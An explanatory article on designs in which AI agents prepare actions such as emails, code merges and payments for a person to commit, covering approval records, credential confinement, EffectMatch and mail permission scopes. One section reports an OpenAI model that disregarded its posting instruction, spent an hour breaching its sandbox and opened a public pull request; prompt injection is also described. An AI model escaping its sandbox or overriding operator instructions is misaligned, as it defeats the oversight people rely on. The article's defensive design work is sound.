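# Staging AI agent actions as drafts for a person to commit

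## What it means to stage an agent's action for a person to commit

Staging an action means that an AI agent prepares it in full and a person decides whether it takes effect. For example, the agent writes an email and a person sends it, or the agent fills in a payment order and a person pays. Agents now work inside mailboxes, code repositories and payment systems, where a mistake can reach other people as soon as the software acts. Staging gives someone a chance to notice the mistake before that happens.

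### Agents, tool calls and side effects

Anthropic's April 2026 policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own work and tool use, whereas older automation followed a fixed script. An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a person's input. Anthropic lists four components: the model; its tools, such as email, a calendar or expense software; the environment the agent runs in; and the harness, which is the instructions and limits the model operates under.

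A language model only produces text, so it cannot send an email or pay a bill by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example the mail program with a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes a way to check such requests, says that the harness normally executes whatever the model proposes. Most human control over agents works by changing what happens between the proposal and the execution.

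Many tool calls only read something, such as a file or a calendar. *Think Before You Act* uses the term "write call" for a call that changes the environment by booking or cancelling something or altering a setting. A side effect is any change outside the agent's own working space, whether or not anyone intended it. A sent email is a side effect, but a scratch file that the agent creates and deletes for itself is not. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, gives an issued payment as an example and explains that such changes are hard to repair because the affected object lies outside the agent's control.

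### An invented example

A hypothetical small firm uses an agent to look after its accounts. One night a supplier emails about an unpaid invoice. The agent finds that the firm's invoice parser, a program that reads amounts and due dates off incoming bills, skipped the invoice. By morning the agent has prepared a reply to the supplier, a pull request (a proposed code change that someone must accept) to fix the parser, and a payment of 4,200 euros. One employee comes in and finds all three waiting.

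Each of the three is a staged action, meaning the agent has fully prepared it but not executed it. The employee is the reviewer, who can commit, edit or reject it. To commit is to take the step that makes the action take effect, which here means sending the reply, merging the pull request or paying the supplier. The commit point is the moment after which nobody can withdraw the action by discarding the draft. For example, the employee can delete the payment order until its commit point, after which the firm has to ask for the money back. The commit point usually comes at the moment of committing, but a mail program that holds each message for a few seconds after the click delays it until the hold ends.

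*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, classifies actions by whether their effects can be undone or offset. A reversible action leaves no trace once someone undoes it, as when a user clears a draft text field. A compensatable action has lasting effects that a second action can offset, such as a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. An irreversible action, such as a completed financial settlement, can be neither undone nor offset. All three drafts on the employee's screen are reversible until the employee commits them. After that, a follow-up email can correct the reply, but the supplier will have read the first one.

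The drafts also depend on one another. If the reply promises payment today, and the employee sends the reply but rejects the payment, the firm has made a false promise even though each decision looked reasonable.

A screen can show an action as awaiting approval even when the software isn't holding it back. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that an agent's own process may hold the credential for merging code, so the merge can go ahead while the human is still reading. An approval can also go stale before execution, as *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) notes, so a careful system checks again at the moment of commit.

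### Staging and its alternatives

Three other arrangements compete with staging. The invented payment shows how they differ.

| Arrangement | When the person decides | What happens to the 4,200 euros overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | After the agent has prepared the action, before it takes effect | The finished order waits for the morning |
| Inline permission prompt | During the run, one step at a time | The agent stops and asks; nobody is awake to answer |
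| Standing permission | Before the run, for a whole class of actions | The payment goes out if the permission covers it |
| Acting first, with a chance to undo | After the effect, if anyone looks | The payment goes out, and the employee may try to recover it |

An inline permission prompt interrupts a running agent and asks for a yes or no before one step. This was the usual form of approval in the 21 widely used agent products that Wang, Li and Tian catalogued in April 2026 for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Fifteen asked for approval at runtime, most of them for single commands or calls. They estimate that one request to a coding agent, such as reorganising a program's login module, can set off dozens of prompts. Designers therefore decide which steps need one. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets its agents edit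 files in the user's own project directories without asking, but always asks before they write elsewhere in the home directory, because a write there could change the agent's own permissions. The platform also has a lower setting, "assist", which comes close to staging because the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them.

With standing permission, the person decides once in advance about a kind of action. Anthropic's apps let users mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. A user can, for example, let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Such permissions tend to grow. Wang and colleagues describe how each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and found only two products that supported narrowing it again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June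 2026, 62 percent of the coding agent's users had either switched off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

That post also announced a newer variant, in which an automated classifier judges each tool call instead of the user. It has been the default in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. Wang and colleagues had written in April that no deployed product trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but that is no longer true. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about such tools, agreed that this is better than constantly prompting the user but pointed out that the other 11 percent got through.

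The last arrangement lets the agent act and relies on repair. It suits a renamed file or a changed label. It needs someone to have built the repair beforehand, and *CoAgent* (2026), a system for running several agents at once, shows what that takes: each tool saves what it will need for a reversal before it changes anything, and carries a script that restores the old state. For sending external mail and executing a payment, *CoAgent* offers no such script, because it holds that none can exist. *Atomix* (2026) is slightly more hopeful about money, since software can refund a charge, but agrees about email. (The two fit together. The party that received the money can refund it; the party that paid can only ask.)

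*Atomix* also reports a direct test. Its developers ran workflows that used a real mail connection and made them fail in five ways, with 100 trials for each combination of failure and method. Under four of the five kinds of failure, acting first and compensating afterwards let out emails that should never have been sent. Holding the email at a gate until the workflow was ready to commit let out no such emails. Two older techniques did equally well once the developers had wired them specially for the email tool. No person took part, and the gate opened on a programmed condition, so the test supports holding back irreversible actions but doesn't show whether a human at the gate would choose well.

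It is also hard to know when an action can be undone. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects models to outside tools, lets a tool's maker label the tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) observes that these labels do not state whether a reverse operation exists, who has the authority to run it, what it costs or how long it remains possible. The protocol's specification warns against relying on the labels unless their source is trusted.

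### Older versions of the same idea

Databases, banks and system administrators had ways of separating preparation from effect long before there were agents. When one transaction touches several databases, a method called two-phase commit has a coordinating program first tell each database to prepare, which means doing the work, recording it safely and guaranteeing that it can finish. If every database reports that it is ready, the coordinator tells them all to commit. Otherwise they all discard the work. The prepared state is a staged action, although the coordinator checks only that the databases are ready, not whether the transaction is a good idea. Sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987, take the opposite approach. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga breaks a long transaction into smaller ones that each take effect at once and each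 have a compensating operation that can undo them. *POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system, SagaLLM, that writes the compensating steps when it plans the work and runs them in reverse if something fails. Banking adds human judgment through the two-person rule, under which one employee enters a payment and a second releases it, and the bank's software prevents the same person from doing both. Infrastructure tools such as Terraform, which administrators use to set up servers, have a "plan" command that lists what the tool would create, change or destroy and an "apply" command that makes the changes. An administrator who reads the plan before applying it does nearly the same thing as the employee does with the agent's three drafts.

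### What an approval covers

Wang and colleagues sorted the approvals in their sample by what the person was approving. In some products, the person approves a single command or call. In others, they approve a batch of related operations, a plan, a finished change to files, or a wider set of permissions. With Devin, a coding agent, the person is asked to approve the plan first and the resulting pull request later.

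For the accounts agent, a request to approve a call might read "Allow access to the payment service?" A request to approve a plan might read "Find the overdue invoice, fix the parser, pay the supplier." A request to approve a finished result shows the employee an amount, an account number, a payee and a date. Wang and colleagues found that the most common prompts also showed the least. Some gave no context and many showed one line of raw command text, while full before-and-after comparisons came mostly with file edits and pull requests. In their survey, two authors coded only a fifth of the sample together. The survey also relies on public documentation, so its counts describe what products offer and cannot show how people use them.

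Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. The company takes this as a sign that users examine plans but click through prompts. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the two rates don't measure the same thing, because most prompts concern harmless routine commands and a user may reject a plan just to have it adjusted. Neither figure covers how often people approve or reject finished work.

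### The case for staging, and the worry

The main argument for staging is that it lets the person judge the agent's results instead of its intentions. GitLab's *UX Proposal*, a design idea from the company behind a large code-hosting platform, makes this argument most plainly. Under the proposal, an agent would run to the end without permission prompts, reading real data while the platform held every change in a temporary store. The user would then see a before-and-after comparison of each change and approve all, some or none of them. Notifications to other people would go out only at that point. GitLab objects to asking beforehand because it makes users consent "in the abstract", before they know what the agent will produce.

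In the invented payment, for example, any reviewer who sees only "Pay the overdue invoice" will agree, because the intention is sensible. The reviewer needs to see the actual order to catch a wrong digit in the account number or a second payment of a bill that a colleague settled last week. If the reviewer rejects the order at that stage, the firm loses only the agent's working time.

GitLab presents the design as a long-term concept and reports no trial of it. It says the platform would have to intercept every kind of change an agent can make, detect whether the data had changed between the run and the approval, and work out which other changes must be dropped when the user rejects one they depend on. Even with all of this built, an agent could not learn from an effect that has not happened. If the firm's decision to pay should depend on the supplier's answer to the reply, an agent that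 stages the reply has to stop there or guess.

The main worry is that the person may approve the action without judging it. A finished result is easier to assess than an intention, but it is also easier to approve without checking, because only a click remains. To check the 4,200 euros properly, the employee would open the invoice, compare the account number with earlier payments and look for a duplicate, which might take several minutes. Approving the payment unchecked takes a second and sends the supplier the same money. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to that year's Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, describe approval fatigue, the habit of confirming without scrutiny, as a weakness that the companies themselves report. They also list batch review among the forms of human oversight that might replace approval of every action.

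In its argument for replacing its approval prompts, Anthropic reports a test in which a vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and swapped one ordinary prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused it. The testers were reviewing shell commands in a practice project that was not their own. An employee reviewing a payment of 4,200 euros from their own firm to a named supplier has more information and more to lose, and may well do better, but the experiment did not test that.

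## How systems ensure that only approved actions run

An agent may prepare an order without paying for it because someone told it to stop there, or because it has no means of paying. The instruction works only if the agent remembers it throughout a long run and ranks it above everything else it reads.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a run in which a model did not follow an instruction about where to post its results. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI was testing it in limited, monitored internal use. Its task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the speedrun's own instructions, which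 are to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. It was running in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that should have blocked outside access. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened pull request 287 on the public repository, a part of the task that earlier models had given up on.

Opening this pull request made the method public, even though a pull request is only a proposal. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six successive record submissions cite it, including one from a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

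OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt the safeguards. It trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, and it added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

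These measures make a violation less likely, but they don't determine whether the agent can commit one. Opening a pull request requires a GitHub login, so the model evidently had access to one, though OpenAI doesn't say whose. A hole in the sandbox would have mattered much less if the agent had no usable login. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a wider shift in agent research from guidance in the prompt to enforcement outside the agent, which doesn't depend on the agent's self-restraint.

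### Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach

Credential confinement means keeping the password, token or key that can commit an action where the agent cannot use it. Hardly anyone had to arrange this before agents because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, the person who approved a merge on GitHub typically also held the login session that carried it out. An agent, however, can use a person's login to take an action that the person has not approved. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict the files and network addresses an agent can reach, but they typically run its terminal commands with access to the user's own logins.

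A system can keep the credential out of the agent's reach in several ways. It can issue a short-lived token that works only for one step of one workflow and one exact piece of content, and give it only to the program that commits. It can restrict the network so that requests to merge or pay go through an intermediary, which checks for a valid approval before forwarding them. Or it can run the agent's tools in a sandbox that has no route to the credential and allows only one call, a request for the action. A deployment may well combine these.

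GitHub has built a version of this into Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents on a repository automatically. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that, by default, everything in an automated job on GitHub shares one machine, where any process can read the login tokens. The designers worried about prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or a bug report and the agent takes it for an instruction, so they put the agent in an isolated container without any tokens. A separate container holds the token for the agent's language model and handles the agent's requests to the model.

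The agent can read the repository, but any change it proposes goes into a buffer. After the agent exits, fixed programs check whether the workflow allows that kind of change and whether the agent has exceeded its quota, for example three pull requests per run. They also strip out secrets and unwanted links. Separate jobs with write permission then make the changes that pass. GitHub claims in its documentation that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository. A person first takes part when a pull request is waiting to be merged, and the repository's branch protection rules determine whose approval counts.

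Confinement is somewhat inconvenient because a coding agent needs compilers, scripts and many other files on the machine. GitHub therefore gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected parts with empty layers. Confinement can also fail if someone overlooks a tool. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a gateway that fills in the real secret only after it has authorized a call, while the agent has only a placeholder name. The gateway governs only the tools routed through it, so the design includes a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports a failure if an overlapping tool still bypasses the gateway.

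Hiding a credential from an agent protects against theft, but the agent may still be able to use the access the credential grants. Anthropic describes a setup in which the system uses a repository's access token to prepare the agent's sandbox, so that the agent can upload code without ever handling the token. In Anthropic's words, credentials that never enter the sandbox "can't be exfiltrated", whether by a user, an attacker or the model itself, but the agent can still upload. Similarly, an accounts agent that cannot read the bank password can still pay anyone if it has a "pay" tool that supplies the password. Staging requires that the agent have no such tool, or that the tool do nothing without an approval. Whether a firm can arrange this for a mailbox depends on which permissions the mail provider offers separately.

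### Guarded commits

A separate program that holds the credential needs a rule for when to use it. A log entry showing that Alice approved something isn't enough, because it doesn't identify the version she saw or the policy she applied. The guarded-commit design from Bindschaedler and colleagues replaces the log entry with an approval record that the program can check when it acts. The design would handle the payment of 4,200 euros as follows.

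When the run begins, a program called the transaction manager records which version of the firm's approval policy is in force and the current position in the ledger. The ledger is append-only, so programs can add entries but never change or delete them. The workflow follows a plan that sets out its steps, the possible routes between them and the points where a person must decide. At each of these points, the system assembles an evidence snapshot, the exact material the reviewer will see. For the payment, that could be the order, the supplier's invoice and a list of earlier payments. The system stores the snapshot along with the version of the software that displayed it, so an auditor can later reproduce what the employee saw.

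The employee then approves, edits or rejects the order, and the system writes an approval record into the ledger. The record contains the decision, the employee's identity and authority, the time, the policy version, and hashes that identify the evidence and the order. A hash is a short code computed from content, so it changes if one digit of the account number changes.

The last component is the adapter, the only program that holds the bank credential. It pays only if four conditions hold:

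1. The run passed through the required approval. The adapter compares the route the run took with the plan, and an approval from a different route doesn't count. The language model never supplies the record of the route.
2. The employee decided under the policy version and the ledger state that the transaction manager noted at the start.
3. The order about to go to the bank has the same hash as the order in the approval record.
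4. If the system reused an earlier approval or applied an automatic rule in place of a fresh decision, the reuse or the rule was valid.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the payment, and either the plan must be checked again or a new decision must be made.

Editing needs extra care because the reviewer commits a version the agent did not write. Suppose the employee changes "we will pay today" to "we will pay on Friday" in the reply to the supplier. The system separately hashes the original reply, the edit and the edited reply. Before it writes the record, it confirms that applying the edit to the original produces the edited reply. The outgoing mail adapter will then send only the Friday version, and any later change voids the approval. An auditor can also see which words came from the agent and which from the employee.

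The bank may also fail to answer after the approval record exists. The adapter then resends the payment with an idempotency key, a label it derives from the hash of the approval record. A payment service that supports such keys recognises the label and doesn't pay a second time, but if the bank ignores the key, a retry can pay the supplier twice.

The system can reuse an earlier approval only if the policy version is the same, the earlier reviewer still has the authority to decide, and the two cases match exactly after the software removes agreed differences in form, such as line endings. It writes a new record for the new case that points back to the original decision, and it cannot base one reused approval on another. Two monthly invoices from the same supplier would normally differ in number and date, so under exact matching both would go to the employee. Automatic rules are looser. A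 firm might let changes that touch only documentation merge without a person, but exclude anything that touches passwords or deployment.

### What the replayed decisions show

Nobody has yet reported a live deployment of the design. Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the plan checker on 999 artificial plans they had generated, some sound and some with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. It sorted all of them correctly. Since they wrote both the plans and the faults, the test confirms that the algorithm works but gives little evidence of how it would handle an agent looking for a way around it.

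They then replayed 271,035 decisions people had made: 33,056 on pull requests written by agents, 236,532 on machine-translated passages for Wikipedia and 1,447 on writing suggestions. For each set, they calculated how many reviews the system would have skipped by reusing approvals and applying rules, and how often the outcome would have differed from the person's decision.

| Decisions | Reviews skipped by reuse alone | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement across all decisions | Disagreement among skipped reviews |
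|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 0.1% | about 1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 25.0% | 10.6% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule applied) | 27.6% | about 38% |

(Both disagreement columns refer to reuse and rules together.)

The 10.6 percent disagreement rate for translation covers all reviews, including those that people would still have done. Among the reviews the system would have skipped, its decision differed from the translator's about 42 percent of the time. Nearly half of the disagreement came from one rule, which passed short texts from low-risk subject areas if they used the right glossary terms and had the right structure; the rest came from reused approvals. In roughly 63 percent of the cases this rule added, the outcome differed from the translator's decision. Its checks couldn't detect clumsy phrasing or awkward word order. Bindschaedler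 and colleagues treat that configuration as a diagnostic and don't recommend it, and they note that the ledger let them trace the added disagreement to this rule.

The pull request figure looks much better, but it measures agreement with whatever the reviewer did. If people approve documentation changes without checking them, a rule that does the same will agree with them almost perfectly. None of the three data sets recorded the reviewers' authority, so the replay could not properly test that part of the reuse check.

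The design also assumes one decision-maker at each approval point, so it does not cover payments that two people must approve. It can prove that an employee approved a given order under a given policy, but it cannot check whether the approval was right.

### Approvals that lapse when the facts change

Suppose the employee approves the payment, and ten minutes later a colleague blocks the supplier after a fraud warning. The order still has the right hash, the approval is on record and the policy is the same. None of the four conditions requires the adapter to recheck the supplier list, so a guarded commit would let the payment through unless the firm had added its own check.

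In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) counts seventeen security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In each case, an approval either did not cover the action that ran or remained valid after the facts it was based on had changed.

*Beyond Approved Actions* presents EffectMatch, a system in which an approval can be used only once and only while the relevant facts stay the same. The application first states exactly which changes the action may make and what must stay as it is. For an invoice, that could be "change the status of invoice 4711 from pending to paid, and nothing else". The user or the application's policy confirms the statement. EffectMatch then ties it to the source of the approval, the current state of the task's data, the version of the plan, an expiry time and a single execution. Immediately before acting, the software checks all of this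 again and marks the approval as used. If the firm has blocked the vendor in the meantime, the state no longer matches and the approval is void. If the program crashes after marking the approval as used, it cannot use that approval to pay again when it restarts.

The protection covers only the data that the application counts as part of the task. If the firm keeps its supplier list in a separate, unconnected system, EffectMatch won't detect that the supplier has been blocked there.

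EffectMatch also compares the result with the approval, because a request can have effects that don't appear in it. For example, a database may contain a trigger, a small program that runs automatically when certain data change. An approved command might mark an invoice as paid, and the trigger might then add a notification that nobody approved, yet the database would report success. EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction that it holds open, collects every change in the tables it watches and compares them with the approved statement. In this case, it would find the notification and cancel both changes. It then records the outcome in a journal that later steps must read before they proceed.

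One experiment shows why a reviewer cannot do this work from the request alone. The developers built 38 pairs of requests that looked identical, but one request in each pair had a hidden extra effect. They gave the language model GPT-5.6 Sol what a reviewer would see before execution, and it let 8 requests through and withheld 30. Because the paired requests looked the same, each of the 8 approvals also let through a request with a hidden effect. A human reviewer with the same information could not tell the paired requests apart either. Comparing the results after execution distinguished the two requests in all 38 pairs.

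In the main tests, agents' recorded tool calls ran against simulated shopping, customer-support and travel systems. For twelve tasks, the experimenters worked out the correct result from the customer's request before anything ran. EffectMatch saved the results of all 36 fault-free runs. The experimenters then introduced faults by dropping a step, repeating one, altering a value or changing an unrelated field. In one run, a customer was due a refund of 35 and the altered result gave 36. EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs that these faults left with a wrong result. No tool reported an error in those runs, so an ordinary workflow that discards its work only when a tool reports an error saved all 117.

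A larger test covered 206 tasks and used the saved result of an earlier clean run as the standard. EffectMatch kept all 618 fault-free runs and saved no wrong results. Direct execution, which has no such check, saved 354 wrong results after dropped steps and 138 after repeated ones. The test shows that the comparison works when the software already has the right answer, but not how a firm would get that answer for a new request.

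The developers also removed parts of the system to see what each one did. Without the comparison of results, all 117 wrong results from the twelve tasks went through. Without the one-use rule, replaying an approval caused a second outside effect in all 20 trials.

In 108 further runs, live agents in three configurations worked on six tasks, with EffectMatch attached in 54 of the runs. Every agent reached the correct result, so these runs test whether the checks interfere with correct work, not whether they catch a live agent's mistakes. Three of the runs with EffectMatch initially failed to save their correct result, but succeeded when repeated after the developers fixed how a run ends. The checks added about a thousandth of a second to a typical task on a local machine.

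The approvals in these experiments came from specifications that the experimenters wrote by hand or from saved results, not from a person. The method needs approvals that precise. An outcome is easy to compare with "Pay 4,200 euros to this account" but hard to compare with "sort out the supplier's complaint". The developers implemented three of the 21 tasks in the public database collection they used. Most of the others needed functions that the prototype doesn't support.

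### The 4,200 euros under both designs

A bank, unlike a database, won't usually hold a payment open while another firm's software inspects the result. For such services EffectMatch needs to control the only credential and to build the request itself from the approved details, and it checks the outcome afterwards. Guarded commits depend on confinement in the same way. The two designs then treat the payment differently if something goes wrong after the employee has approved it:

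| What happens after approval | Guarded commit | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alters the account number in the order | The hash no longer matches, so the adapter blocks the payment | The software builds the request from the approved details, so the altered number never reaches the bank |
| A colleague blocks the supplier | The payment goes out, unless the firm has added its own check | The approval is void if the supplier list counts as part of the task's state |
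| The bank's reply gets lost | The adapter retries with the same idempotency key | The software looks for evidence of the payment; if it finds too little, it records the outcome as uncertain and does not resend |
| The agent calls the bank directly | The call fails for lack of a credential | The call fails for lack of a credential |

If the bank's reply is lost, retrying gets the supplier paid without bothering anyone, provided the bank honours the key. Stopping is safer if the bank might not, but someone then has to find out what happened, and the supplier may wait for the money. For a single payment of this size, calling the bank seems worth the trouble. A firm that makes thousands of payments a day would probably want retries and a bank that supports them.

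The firm could also use EffectMatch's journal to decide when to send the supplier the reply promising payment today. The email would stay a draft until the journal shows that the money went out as approved, and it would remain a draft if the outcome is uncertain.

But suppose the invoice was forged, the agent copied the fraudster's account number from it, and the employee didn't notice. Both designs would work as intended and still send the money to the fraudster, because the employee approved that account, the hash matches, and nobody has blocked the supplier.

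## Inbox agents that draft messages for the user to send

Email had a commit step long before there were agents. A mail program keeps an unfinished message in a Drafts folder, and the recipient doesn't see it until the user presses Send. An inbox agent picks out the messages that need an answer and drafts replies in that folder for the user to send, edit or delete. Whether the agent could also send them itself depends on the product and on the company that runs the mailbox.

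### From incoming message to waiting draft

Superhuman is a subscription mail program for Gmail and Outlook accounts. Its *Auto Reminders & Auto Drafts* describes three situations in which the Auto Drafts feature writes a message. When an email that needs a reply arrives, the software drafts one right away. When someone asks to meet, it drafts a reply listing the user's free times. When the user is waiting for an answer, it drafts a follow-up about an hour before the reminder for that conversation is due.

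Suppose the supplier's email about the unpaid invoice arrives in such an inbox. The software first classifies it as needing a reply, without any rules from the user, and then gathers context. *Introducing*, co-founder Rahul Vohra's announcement of the current version of Superhuman, lists the sources as the user's other emails, the calendar, the web, and any files and links that the user or a colleague has added to a shared knowledge base. For the supplier's email, the software might find last month's correspondence about the same account.

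Next it writes the reply in the user's style. Superhuman analyses a sample of recent emails when a user first turns on its AI features, and adjusts tone, length and structure to each correspondent. Users can add standing preferences, such as no meetings on Wednesdays. If more than one answer makes sense, buttons above the draft switch between versions. If the software cannot infer a name or a date, it leaves a placeholder and warns users who press Send without replacing it. This check is useful but covers only the gaps the software has recognised, so a wrongly inferred payment date triggers no warning.

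The draft then stays in the conversation and in the Drafts folder, where the user can send it with one click, edit it or discard it. Marking the conversation as done doesn't delete the draft.

Once a day, the software revises waiting drafts if something has changed. This solves a real problem, because a reply written on Monday that promises payment "tomorrow" is wrong by Tuesday. It also means that an employee who reads the draft on Monday and sends it on Tuesday may send words they haven't read. In a guarded commit, a change to the text would void the approval. Here the employee approves nothing until the moment of sending, so the only protection is to read the draft again. (Superhuman stops updating a draft once the user edits it, so an employee who wants the text to stay put can change a word.)

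Most well-known mail tools draft a reply only after the user asks for one. In Gmail and Outlook in 2026, according to AI Central's *The Agentic Mailroom*, the user opens a message, decides that it deserves a reply, asks for a draft and edits the result. Superhuman instead drafts the reply before the user opens the message.

People can review a draft better if they decide what they want to say before reading it. Someone who asks for a draft has read the incoming email and usually knows what they want to say, perhaps "decline, but offer next week", so they can compare the draft with that intention. Someone who finds a finished reply may read it together with the email, before they have formed an intention to compare it with.

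### Which products can send

Some products leave the draft in the mailbox, and the user sends it like any other email. Others can send the email themselves but ask the user first. Asking can work just as well if the user sees the finished message, but it is often a setting that someone can switch off.

Whether Claude can send email itself depends on which Anthropic product the user has. In Anthropic's *Claude for Outlook*, an add-in still in beta, Claude reads the open message and places a reply in Outlook's compose pane with the recipients, subject and body filled in. Every draft and calendar invitation waits there for the user to click Send. Anthropic also offers a Gmail connector, which links Claude to a Gmail account. Anthropic's list of the connector's tools includes sending, replying and forwarding as well as creating drafts. Claude asks before it sends, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude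 can now send Gmail emails*. This is only the default, and on Team and Enterprise plans the account's owners decide whether members may let these actions run without asking.

When Anthropic announced the change, 9to5Google noted that Claude, when asked to reply to an email, could now send the response without the user seeing it. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported that many users disliked the idea. Someone has to choose to waive the review, but many people probably will, since most Claude Code users have loosened their permission checks.

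The always-on personal agents that appeared in autumn 2026 can also send messages. OpenAI's Dots run on their own cloud computers and connect to the user's apps. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports OpenAI's example of a Dot that noticed its user had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after the user approved. Dots have built-in rules about when to ask for approval, and users can write their own. In December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* reported that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. This saves the user some repetition, but a Dot could also treat approval for one email as covering a slightly different one, and OpenAI gives no rule for where the earlier permission ends.

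OpenAI says its safety checks help Dots follow instructions such as drafting an email and waiting for approval. For ordinary tasks, then, whether a Dot waits appears to depend on the model following instructions and on software that monitors it. When Dots do background research without an assignment, their tools are read-only, so a Dot cannot send a message even if it misjudges the situation. It presumably cannot save a draft in the mailbox either, because that would change the app's content.

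In October, Anthropic's Duet was still a research preview with a US waiting list. It can draft replies for the user to review as part of a morning briefing, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's statement that the agent is "designed to ask before it sends a message". Duet shows the user exactly what it plans to do before sending, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*. Sending a message is thus one of the few actions that still need the user's approval, while Anthropic leaves many others to the automatic classifier that replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code.

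Showing the exact message helps only if the user reads it. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the tester clicked "Details" to read the email ChatGPT had prepared and then clicked "Allow". A user could presumably click "Allow" without reading the email. When the same tester asked Google's Gemini to send an email, it replied that it could not.

| Product | When it drafts | Who sends | Can the user waive the click? |
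|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Auto Drafts | Before the user opens the message | The user, with one click | Superhuman describes no such setting |
| Gmail with Gemini | On request | The user | The chatbot told a tester it could not send |
| Outlook with Copilot | On request | The user | AI Central describes no such setting |
| Claude for Outlook | On request | The user | No |
| Claude's Gmail connector | On request | Claude, after approval by default | Yes, unless the owner of a team account forbids it |
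| Dots | On request or unprompted | The Dot, after approval | At least partly, through earlier permission and the user's own rules |
| Duet | On request or in a morning briefing | Duet, after showing the message | Unclear |
| Muse | Unprompted | Unclear | Unclear |

Muse is Meta's personal agent, and Dots and Duet followed its early success. An account of a user who rejects Muse's drafts appears below.

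The table describes features individually, and a mailbox can have several connected at once. Superhuman sends its Auto Drafts only when the user clicks, but its Ask AI assistant can write and send an email in a single request, as Messina announced on the product-listing site Product Hunt. Superhuman also supplies a connector that lets Claude draft and send email from the user's accounts, according to Anthropic's *Superhuman Mail*. An employee who relies on the click in one program may have allowed another program to send email without it.

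### What the mail permissions allow

When a user connects an agent to a mailbox, the mail provider lists the scopes the agent's maker has requested, which are named permissions that the provider's servers enforce. If a scope allowed drafting but not sending, the provider would refuse any attempt by the agent to send. This would be the simplest form of credential confinement, because the agent could hold its login and still be unable to commit.

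Gmail has no permission scope that lets an app draft emails without also letting it send them, although it has one for sending alone. Google's list describes the gmail.compose scope as permission to "Manage drafts and send emails", and according to Google's instructions, that scope is sufficient for sending an existing draft. Even the narrower scope for add-ons, which works only while the user is interacting with the add-on, combines drafting and sending. Another scope lets an app insert emails into the mailbox, but Google doesn't describe it as a way to manage drafts.

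A company that wants its Gmail agent only to draft must therefore request permission to send and then block sending in its own software, for example by confining the access token to a separate program. This can work, but the user cannot confirm it from Google's consent screen, which looks the same for a tool that only drafts as for one that sends whatever it writes. If the agent can run its own code on a machine where the token is stored, Google will not stop it from sending.

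Microsoft requires separate permissions for drafting and sending email. A program needs Mail.ReadWrite to create a draft, according to Microsoft's documentation, and Mail.Send to send it, according to Microsoft's *message send*. The shared-mailbox version of the drafting permission carries the note "Does not include permission to send mail", according to *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, an entry in a third-party reference. A firm can thus give an agent Mail.ReadWrite without Mail.Send and rely on Microsoft's servers to reject any attempt to send, even if the agent obeys instructions hidden in an incoming email.

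The separation has a drawback, because Mail.ReadWrite also lets a program read, change and delete mail throughout the mailbox. In *Mail.Write permission granularity*, a developer using the name poiuytrez (2021) asked Microsoft for a narrower permission that would only allow creating messages, and called the existing one "way too large".

Until the end of 2026, the permission also lets a program rewrite the subject, body and recipients of messages the user has already received. This weakens staging because a compromised agent can alter the messages a person would check a draft against. For example, it could put a fraudster's account number in a payment and change the number in the supplier's original email to match, so an employee who compared the two would find that they agree. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces that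 from 31 December such changes will need a stronger permission, which an organisation's administrator must approve.

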